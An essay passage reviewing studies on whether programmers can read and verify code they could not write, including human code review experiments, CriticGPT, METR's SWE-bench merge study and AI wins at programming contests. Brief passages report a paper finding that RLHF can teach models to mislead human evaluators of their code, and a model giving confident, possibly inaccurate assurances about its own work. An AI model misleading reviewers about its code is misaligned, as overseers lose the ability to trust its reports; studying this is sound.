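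Students averaged 77% on tracing code without loops, 48% on tracing code with loops, 40% on explaining code and 37% on writing it. These averages depend on which questions the examiners chose, so the small gap between explaining and writing may not mean much. Still, "people can read it" covers two quite different abilities, because someone can trace every step of a program without being able to explain what it is for.

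Lopez and colleagues then calculated how well each skill predicted writing, measured as the share of variance explained. This share is 0% if a student's tracing score doesn't help predict their writing score and 100% if it predicts it perfectly. Tracing loops explained 39% of the variance in writing, explaining code accounted for 31%, and the two together explained 46%. The separate shares add up to more than 46% because they overlap. Of the 46 points, 15 came only from tracing, 7 only from explaining, and 24 from what the two skills had in common. Some later papers quote the 15% and 7% as if they were each skill's whole contribution, which makes the links look far weaker than they were.

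One of those papers is a repeat of the analysis at another university in 2009. Venables, Tan and Lister, in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, found stronger links among 32 students. Tracing explained 50% of the variance in writing, explaining code 49%, and the two together 66%. One of the pieces of code to explain had three lines:

`c = b; b = a; a = c;`

Short code isn't always easy to understand. Of the 32 students, 14 got full marks for saying that a short piece of code swaps the values of a and b, while 18 got full marks on a longer piece that prints the largest of three numbers.

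Students who got less than half of the tracing questions right rarely wrote good programs, but above that level, better tracing made little difference. Two of the writing tasks needed loops, one to print running totals and the other to average a list of numbers. Among students who could trace most of the code, ten of the twelve who could also explain both pieces of code did well on these tasks, compared with two of the twelve who couldn't. The groups are small, so these proportions could easily change, but the pattern suggests that writing code is more closely tied to understanding what code is for than to following its steps.

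Writing may not be a single skill either. The third writing task, calculating speeding fines, needed no loop. Scores on the two loop tasks accounted for 54% of the variance in scores on this task, while tracing and explaining together accounted for 66% of the variance in overall writing scores.

The early researchers proposed that students learn to trace code, then to explain it, then to write it. In *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (2022), Fowler, Smith and colleagues tested this idea on more than 600 students in a Python course. The model with the original order was not among those that fit the data best, though similar models were. Fowler and colleagues concluded that correlations from a single exam can't establish which skill to teach first. Students who work harder may improve at all three.

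The gap may also close with practice. Fowler and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Harrington and Cheng, who found that the difference between tracing and writing had largely disappeared by a second programming course. Others have suggested that the questions in that study were not equally difficult.

Reading and writing code are therefore closely related but separate skills, at least in beginners. Many of these students could work through a loop someone else had written but couldn't reliably write one that averages a list of numbers. Any professional could write that loop, so a gap between reading and writing can appear even when the program is simple.

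### Practised programmers

In *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2014), Siegmund and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 people while they worked out what short programs would output. The same people also looked for syntax errors, which they could do without understanding the program. Understanding code produced more activity than looking for syntax errors in five left-hemisphere regions that neuroscientists link to working memory, attention and language.

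In *Neurological Divide* (2020), Krueger and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they typed code and ordinary prose. Writing prose relied more on language areas in the left hemisphere, while writing code relied more on areas in the right hemisphere that neuroscientists link to planning and spatial reasoning.

One of the two experiments compared reading code with looking for typing mistakes, and the other compared writing code with writing prose, so together they can't support the conclusion that people read code with one half of the brain and write it with the other. A proper test would scan the same people reading and writing the same programs, but a difference in which brain areas were active still wouldn't show which activity is harder.

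In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia and colleagues tracked 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of their time trying to understand programs. This shows that understanding code takes more than being able to follow it on the page. It doesn't show that reading is harder than writing, since developers may simply read many more lines than they write.

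People also overestimate how much they have understood. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, reused an earlier experiment in which 50 students and 13 professional developers read pieces of real open-source Java, each 18 to 75 lines long. In 304 of 440 cases, the reader claimed to understand the code. In 89 of those 304 (29%), the reader got at least two of three questions about it wrong. Readers answered all three correctly only 77 times. So programmers who say they can read an AI-written program but couldn't have written it may be wrong about being able to read it.

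The software developer Joel Spolsky wrote in 2000 that "It's harder to read code than to write it", the opposite of the usual view in discussions of AI-written code. His essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* criticised the browser company Netscape for throwing away its old code and starting again. He argued that programmers think old code is a mess because they find reading it harder than writing something new.

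His maxim and the student studies can both be right, because they concern different kinds of reading. A reader needs to know what a loop is and what dividing by two does to follow the halving loop. Changing one line in a program of 100,000 lines also requires knowing how the rest of the program depends on that line. An odd-looking check might be there because the program once crashed on an old printer, and the reason may not be clear from the check. Someone writing a replacement can ignore the printer until a customer reports a problem with it.

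The writing tasks also differ, since Spolsky's programmers write whatever design they find natural, while a student in an exam has to solve the problem as set. A programmer can find it easier to write their own version of a program than to understand the existing one, even if they could never have thought of the existing one themselves.

### Code people wrote, prompted for or had never seen

AI tools create a case between reading and writing, where a programmer requests and accepts code but doesn't write it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how well people understand such code. In their crossover design, every participant worked under every condition, so each could be compared with themselves. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java.

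Each of the three tasks called for a single method, a named block of code that does one job. One method removes the last line break from a piece of text, another turns percentages into grades, and the third calculates an invoice. Each participant wrote one method by hand, produced another with the help of an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the remaining task. The researchers balanced the assignment of tasks to these conditions and randomised the order. Participants could search the web throughout the programming phase but could use AI for only one task. Before moving on, they had to correct their code until it passed the researchers' tests.

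Participants learned only then that they would have to find errors. The researchers planted four errors in the two methods each participant had written, for example by changing a plus to a minus or making a loop run once too often. For the third task, they supplied a ready-made solution with five errors. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code, without running it.

| | Self-written | AI-generated with the participant | Unseen |
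|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were about 20% faster on code they had written themselves than on code they had generated, and found 11% more errors. The estimates in the third row come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people, tasks and the order of work. In that model, participants needed 22% less time per error on their own code than on generated code, but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.043; 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 38% less time). There is much stronger evidence that they needed less time per error on generated code than on unseen code (52% less, p < 0.001). Unseen code took them about 2.7 times as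 long per error as their own.

Using the chatbot cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. For methods this small, the ten minutes saved outweigh the half minute participants lost later and the errors that came from using the chatbot. That might not be true for a program that someone has to maintain for years.

Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. A programmer who returns to their own code after a year might do little better than a stranger. The task also tested checking as well as reading.

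Reading the unseen code most resembles receiving a finished AI-written program. Even in a single method, with a description of what it should do, participants missed a third of the errors. The unseen code differed from the other code mainly in that participants had played no part in producing it. Two of the three unseen solutions came from a language model and the third from a widely used library, so the result doesn't show that AI-written code is especially hard to read. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen code as an example, but a language model had written that too.

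In an unplanned analysis, participants who kept more of the chatbot's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. Not all participants seemed aware of the gap in their understanding: 12 of 33 rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of the generated code, 18 rated both the same, and three rated the generated code higher.

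The chatbot was modest by current standards. It ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for the researchers to host themselves, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Given only the description of the grade calculator, it failed on the first attempt ten times out of ten, so participants had to correct it or explain the task better. With a stronger model they might learn less about the code, because they would have less to fix. Oertel and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that better code would match what developers expect and so be easier to understand. Another experiment they describe points towards less learning. Among 54 students who built websites, those who used a coding agent, which does more of the work unaided, knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

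### Why someone couldn't write it

If a programmer really understands an AI-written program but says they couldn't easily have written it, they may have lacked the time, the idea, or knowledge of the syntax or a library.

Forgotten syntax is the least interesting reason people can read code they could not easily write. A programmer may know what a program should do but not remember how to express it in Java. One of McCracken's students had a plan but "did not know how to carry it out in Java". Reading is easier because the programmer only has to recognise the right symbols, not recall them. A reference manual usually solves the problem in minutes.

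A library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use. The task of removing a line break, for example, takes one line for anyone who knows that a popular Java library has a method for it. People can guess what a clearly named method does the first time they see it, but they can't use it in their own code until they know it exists. Several of Oertel's participants said generated code differed from what they would have written partly because it used functions they didn't know. Learning a large library can take days or weeks, but most competent programmers could do it.

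These two reasons don't explain everything, even for beginners. Lopez and colleagues ignored small syntax errors when marking their writing questions and gave students documentation for the library methods they might need, but the average score was still 37%.

Lack of time matters more as programs get longer. A programmer who writes 100 finished lines a day (a made-up figure) would need 100 working days to write a 10,000-line program, even if every line was routine. Being unable to finish it in a week doesn't show that they couldn't finish it in a year. An AI system that delivers it in an hour may be superhuman in the speed-and-cost sense.

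A missing idea is different, because a programmer may not find it even with a manual and a free month. Someone can know what & and subtraction do and still never think of the power-of-two line. Even then, they may lack training more than ability. The students who had never heard of stacks, for example, could have learned the idea in a single lecture. Failing to find an idea shows a limit of ability only when the person knows the relevant background and has plenty of time.

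People can't always tell which of these held them back. The students in McCracken's study most often complained of lack of time, but the teachers thought many had no idea how to solve the problem. A better way to find out is to give a programmer the specification without the solution, then add a manual, the library's documentation and more time, and see whether they can write the code.

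## Experiments on judging code written by others

Oertel's participants missed a third of the errors in code they had never seen, even though they knew it contained some. Reviewers usually don't know whether the code contains errors. People who argue that AI-written code can't be superhuman if they can read it often assume that they would notice if it were wrong. Researchers tested that assumption on human-written code long before language models could program, and reviewers missed more errors than one might hope.

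### Faults in code that people wrote

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security flaws. It had seven known flaws of three kinds. SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a site's database through an ordinary form. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets one website send requests to another in a logged-in visitor's name.

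None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some of their apparent skill may just be a greater willingness to report flaws.

Those developers knew they were looking for security problems. In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment closer to everyday code review, described in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. The reviewers didn't know that the experiment was about security.

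Everyone's version contained an ordinary bug that appears only in an unusual case. For 80 reviewers it also contained an SQL injection, because the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command. The other 66 had a different security flaw, in the code that calculates what an employee pays for extra days off:

`return numOfDaysToBuy * getVacationPriceMultiplier(employeeLevel) * 10;`

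Someone who has never programmed can more or less read this line. It multiplies the number of days by a price that depends on the employee's seniority. But the program doesn't stop an employee from buying minus five days, which makes the price negative, so the company owes the employee money.

| Fault | Reviewers who had it in their code | Found it in the first review |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) |
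| No check for negative days | 66 | 14 (21%) |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) |

Almost four in five reviewers missed that the code accepted a negative number of days. They don't seem to have been less careful than the others, since the two groups found the ordinary bug at similar rates (56% and 49%). Braz and colleagues had expected the difference. Programmers learn from textbooks what an SQL injection looks like, but reviewers have to realize on their own that someone might order a holiday with a negative number of days. The fault is probably also harder to notice because a check is missing and no line is wrong.

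The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and asked the 80 people who had missed it to look again. Of those, 60 still didn't find it. Some may have lost interest, as they were volunteers and the only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. Even so, lack of suspicion explains only some of the misses.

Companies can assign more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently has a 21% chance of noticing the negative days, the chance that at least one notices is 51% with three reviewers and 91% with ten. Real reviewers probably do worse, because whatever misled one is likely to mislead the next. Braz and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether more reviewers make software more secure.

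### Paid reviewers against an AI critic

OpenAI ran a similar test on AI-written code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write code reviews, and compared it with contractors it paid to produce training data for ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example, although most of the programs were quite short.

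To know what there was to find, the researchers had contractors plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In the paper's illustration, a function should return a list of n separate empty lists, and the contractor changes its last line to this:

`return [[]] * n`

It looks right, but Python makes one empty list and refers to it n times, so an item added to one list appears in all of them. The contractors were also supposed to confirm that an AI reviewer missed each planted bug at least once in three attempts. If anything, this requirement should have made the test harder for the AI reviewers.

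Contractors working alone caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. When other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time when the mistakes were ones ChatGPT had made by itself. Those mistakes were easier for people to catch, partly because the researchers could only include ones that a person had already caught.

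A faulty program can look correct, as one of ChatGPT's mistakes shows. ChatGPT was asked for a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. The program it wrote would also open files in a folder called `/safedir2`, because it checks whether a file's location starts with "/safedir". That check sounds like exactly what the task requires. CriticGPT spotted the problem, though it also exaggerated several lesser ones in the same program.

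False alarms were CriticGPT's main weakness. It reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, and the same was true of the 30 developers in 2013. Some contractors therefore started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own, but they caught only about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added any, so they mostly contributed by removing false alarms.

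CriticGPT is a superhuman reviewer in the group-relative sense, with OpenAI's contractors as the group. McAleese and colleagues wrote that it was "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". They attributed the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. Better pay or a specialist in the right library might have fixed the first two problems.

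In another experiment in the same paper, contractors saw two AI-written solutions to a programming contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and reviews from an early AI critic made no significant difference. The researchers had to generate many solutions to find suitable pairs, and they suspect the reviews didn't help because the critic used far less computing power than that search.

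This comes close to the beyond-evaluation sense, since people looked at two programs and struggled to say which one worked. But the researchers knew which one worked because they had run the tests. People's ability to evaluate a program therefore depends on whether they may run it, just as their ability to write one depends on whether they may use a manual.

Ratings from people who misjudge code are also risky as training data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training a model on human approval can make people misjudge its programs more often. The stricter test from the 2021 discussion was meant to detect this problem.

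### Code that passes its tests

Passing tests is a weaker sign of quality for ordinary software than for contest problems, where the tests settle whether a solution counts as correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates how much weaker it is.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system solves a problem by writing a patch (a proposed change to the code) that passes automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers said whether they would merge each of 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

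Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

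The 68% means that experienced maintainers would have rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. Many of these were near misses, since the maintainers thought the human patches were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable. One expert's verdict on a patch is evidently partly a matter of taste. But taste doesn't explain the whole gap, because when METR counted every patch more than 80% of the way there as acceptable, the AI systems still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

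The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but broke something else. The rest passed the tests but didn't properly solve the problem. Patches from Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than those from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional patches that passed were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved mainly in how well its code was written.

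This is good evidence that expert readers notice things that tests miss. It doesn't show how much the experts missed, because nobody had a complete list of the faults in the patches. The changes were also small, with the human ones averaging about 17 lines, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use.

The result doesn't show the limit of what AI systems can do, because the models had one attempt at each problem and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the faults, and Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark because of growing contamination, which means that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.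 A model that remembers a solution can pass the tests without working it out, which is another reason not to rely on the tests alone.

### Faults that only reading revealed

Maintainers of well-known projects expect to read the code people send them, while many users of AI tools run the program to see whether it works. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Bangladesh by surveying 116 people who use AI coding tools, most of them software engineers, and watching 14 developers build a small web application with tools of their choice. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which someone describes what they want and leaves the code to an AI system.

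Participants described three faults that survived a working demonstration and came to light only when somebody read the code:

- The AI tool had used out-of-date versions of other people's software packages, which can cause trouble later.
- The part of an application that ran on the server and the part that ran in the browser no longer agreed about the form of the data they exchanged.
- A bug fix had silently switched off input validation, the kind of check whose absence let employees buy negative holidays.

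A demonstration with valid data can't expose that last fault, because the program works correctly until someone enters data it should reject. This example comes from a written survey answer, so it relies on one person's account of their own work.

Only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one of the 116 respondents had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. However, the survey has no comparison with human-written code, and nearly all programmers have probably approved a colleague's buggy change at some point.

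People who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often, with a correlation of −0.53 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship). Latif and colleagues warn that the same people gave both answers, and that a generally conscientious person might give the better answer to both questions. The survey therefore can't establish that reading prevents bugs, though the faults in the list make it plausible.

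About one in ten people with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. The 2013 experiment gives some reason to doubt that the more experienced readers also found more faults.

By this time some teams routinely used AI systems to check AI-written code. One developer's company used a cheaper model for most tasks and a more powerful one when something needed thorough verification. But an AI system's explanations can also discourage checking. One survey respondent approved a change after a quick skim because the model's description was so confident and included a tidy list of the unusual cases the code supposedly handled. Unlike CriticGPT, which was used to look for faults in a program, this model was giving assurances about its own work.

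Familiarity helped some of the developers the researchers watched. Halfway through each session, the researchers asked them to explain, fix or change part of the application they were building. Three couldn't find the relevant code. Two others had typed hardly any of their code but found the right place as quickly as people who had written everything by hand, because their teams had instructed the AI tool always to organise code the way they were used to. This suggests a team can make AI-written code easier to review by deciding in advance how it should be organised, at least in small applications.

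### Missed faults and the word "superhuman"

Competent programmers can read a lot of ordinary code without noticing what is wrong with it. The code for the holiday price is one short line, and 52 of 66 reviewers missed the error in it. The common reply that AI-written code isn't superhuman because people can verify it is therefore false for such code, if "verify" means noticing errors by reading. Code that looks readable may be superhuman in the beyond-evaluation sense.

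One objection is that a person wrote the holiday program, and nobody would call that person superhuman. If code were superhuman whenever readers overlooked its faults, careless programmers would write superhuman code more often than careful ones. On this view, the experiments show that human attention is limited, but they don't show how well machines write code.

I find no good answer to this objection as far as the author's ability is concerned.

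A fault that reviewers miss still counts against the program. None of these experiments provides the independent evidence of quality that the beyond-evaluation sense of "superhuman" also requires.

But the objection doesn't show that people can verify the code. A company that relies on one reviewer to catch security flaws has a problem whether a person or a model wrote the code, and the problem grows when there is more code than anyone has time to read.

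How bad the problem is depends on what people may do besides read the code. Anyone who tried the holiday program with −5 days would see the fault immediately, and anyone told about the fault could confirm it in seconds, as Christiano argued about security holes in general. Most reviewers didn't think of trying a negative number. Such ideas can come from tests, a second reviewer or an AI critic, so a team with these aids may be well able to judge a program that one unaided reader cannot.

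To show that people are worse at judging AI-written code than human-written code, researchers would have to give the same reviewers programs of both kinds that do the same jobs and contain similar known faults, and find that the reviewers missed more faults in the AI-written ones. Braz and colleagues used only human-written code, and McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs only into code written by ChatGPT. The maintainers in METR's study judged both kinds, but they were deciding what they would accept, and there was no list of known faults to check their answers against.

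## Contests and timed tests against skilled programmers

Programming contests score code by running it on hidden inputs, so nobody has to judge it by reading it. AI systems can enter under much the same rules as people, including some of the best programmers in the world. This makes contests the most direct test of whether AI is "superhuman" in the sense of being better than the best humans.

### Two kinds of contest

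In an algorithm contest, each problem has exact right answers, and the hard part is computing them fast enough. Suppose the input is a list of 200,000 numbers, some of them negative, and the program has two seconds to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list. For the short list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 5, from the stretch 4, −1, 2. Adding up every stretch separately would take too long, because a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion of them.

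A much faster program goes through the list once. At each number, it finds the largest total of any stretch ending there, which is the larger of the number alone and the number plus the previous total. In the short list these totals are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, and the answer is the largest, 5. The people who set such problems write their own solutions beforehand, partly to get the right answers for the hidden inputs.

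A heuristic contest sets a problem that nobody expects a program to solve perfectly in the time allowed, such as planning the shortest delivery route through thousands of addresses in two seconds. Any route that visits every address is valid, and shorter routes score better. A typical entry starts with a rough plan, makes small random changes and keeps most of the ones that help. The organisers may have an approach in mind, but they don't know the best possible score, and a contestant can find a better approach. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its AI agent won a four-hour heuristic contest against 804 people with a method that did better than the organisers' intended solution.

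### The 2025 finals

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs algorithm and heuristic programming contests, holds its World Tour Finals every year for about a dozen of the strongest contestants in each. In July 2025 an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic final, working by itself for ten hours. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat it by about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5% according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model led for most of the contest and finished ahead of the other 11 people. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough for the algorithm final, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

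AI systems did better at algorithms later in 2025. In the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours, and a team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems that year, which no student team managed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of them and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions.

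### AtCoder, July 2026

The next heuristic final lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants worked on a single problem, waited at least five minutes between submissions and could submit nothing between ten at night and eight in the morning. The final ranking used new inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs behind the provisional scores did not help. The organisers chose a problem that they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system won. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

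The algorithm final was held the next day and allowed seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists A and B at 900 points each, C at 1,500, and D and E at 2,500 each. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300. The runner-up scored 4,300, and none of the 12 human finalists solved C or E.

The runner-up must therefore have solved A, B and D, since 900 + 900 + 2,500 = 4,300. So no finalist solved C, although the organisers had given it far fewer points than D. The AI system solved A, B and C quickly. After two hours it was still failing on D and E, but no person had solved more than one problem by then. The system solved D after about three hours and E later.

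The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, told viewers it was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that let the model use more computing power during the contest. He said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The Decoder gives no figure for the computing power, so it is hard to say what the victory cost.

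### The International Olympiad in Informatics, August 2026

NVIDIA published more detail about its attempt at a different contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for secondary-school pupils. Nearly 400 pupils from more than 90 countries and regions took part in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Xu Qiwen of China came first with 498.27 points out of 600. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems during the contest. They believe it was the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on any set of IOI problems. A year earlier, OpenAI's system had finished behind five contestants.

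NVIDIA entered unofficially but kept to the contestants' limits. Its system had two five-hour sessions with three problems each. It could run code but not use the internet. It could submit at most 50 programs per problem, and no more than one a minute. IOI problems have parts worth separate points, so a correct but slow program can still earn some of the points.

The limits didn't cover computing power, and the system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. It worked on each problem in five rounds:

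1. It wrote 200 candidate programs (1,000 in the last round).
2. It chose ten of them to submit. In the first four rounds it grouped similar candidates and took one from each group. In the last, it ran every candidate on 100 inputs it had made itself and took the ten that scored highest.
3. It used the points that each submission earned to guide the next round.

That makes 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. A contestant can also try an idea, look at the score and try something else, but nobody can write 5,400 programs in a five-hour session. On the 2025 problems, repetition raised an earlier version of the model's average score from 304 points with a single attempt at each problem to 502 after five rounds.

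Luck also explains some of the margin. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a simpler version of the system five times on the 2026 problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one of the five runs would have lost to Xu. They also caution that in the live run the system had the same hours and number of submissions as the contestants, but not the same resources.

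The AtCoder finals are better evidence on whether AI is superhuman in the sense of beating the best human, because the finalists are among the best competitive programmers of any age, while Xu is the best of 400 school pupils. A stronger programmer who never enters contests might exist, but it would be unreasonable to assume so after a 4,000-point gap.

### Professionals on the clock

Contest problems are short puzzles with complete specifications. The evaluation organisation METR uses longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt many of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents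 and tells them to finish as fast as they can. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success.

METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of a task. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

`chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)`

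Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever b is. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 3-hour tasks 90% of the time and at 54-hour tasks a third of the time.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours. "Half the time" is an average across tasks near the horizon, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

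METR's tasks became too easy during 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks it adopted in January take people eight hours or more, and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

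Models did worse on tasks where METR asked for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results partly support the programmers who refuse to call a tool superhuman until it can both decide on the design and write the code.

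The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that different assumptions changed the horizons but hardly affected their rate of growth. METR's average leaves out people who gave up on a task, who would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR, however, suspects that its horizons are too long, because its professionals start each task without knowing the project, and someone who already knew it would be faster.

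Individual people also differ a lot. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between them would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

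None of these comparisons is against the best programmer alive. METR's contractors are a much more demanding comparison group than the crowd workers of 2021, but beating them is superhuman only relative to that group. The method is also of little use for tasks that nobody can do, because a task's length is normally based on how long it took the people who finished it.

### A hiring test with and without a clock

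Contests stop everyone at the same moment, so they don't show who would have won with more time. A hiring test for jobs making Anthropic's software run faster gives some idea. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how successive Claude models overtook the candidates who took it.

Candidates get a slow program for a simulated computer chip and have to speed it up. They are scored on the number of clock cycles the program takes. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic lets them use AI tools. Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of the candidates within the original four-hour limit, so Hume made the test harder. Hume also cut the limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule and delayed hiring.

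Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best two-hour result by a person, who had relied heavily on Claude 4. At one point in its session, Opus 4.5 stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory made further improvement impossible. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and it then found the trick. Candidates who get stuck at the same point don't get that help, so they don't learn that further improvement is possible.

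| Clock cycles | Who, and in how long |
|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4, many hours with extra computing |
| about 1,790 | The best person in two hours; Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved setup |
| Substantially fewer (no figure given) | The best person, no time limit |

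Opus 4.5 won under the two-hour limit, but a person had the best result when there was no limit. The model improved by only 92 cycles between 2 and 11.5 hours, while the strongest candidates used their extra time to build tools, including small compilers that rearranged the instructions for them. The winner can therefore depend on the time limit. This result isn't a good guide to who is ahead today, because newer models may well have passed the human record since.

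The results depend on how familiar the problem is as well as on the time allowed. Hume first replaced the test with a version of a hard problem from Anthropic's own work, and Opus 4.5 solved it, probably because engineers had written so much about similar problems. The next replacement used puzzles with a tiny, very unusual instruction set, and Hume's colleagues could still beat Opus 4.5 on those.

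### Who else could have written the winning programs?

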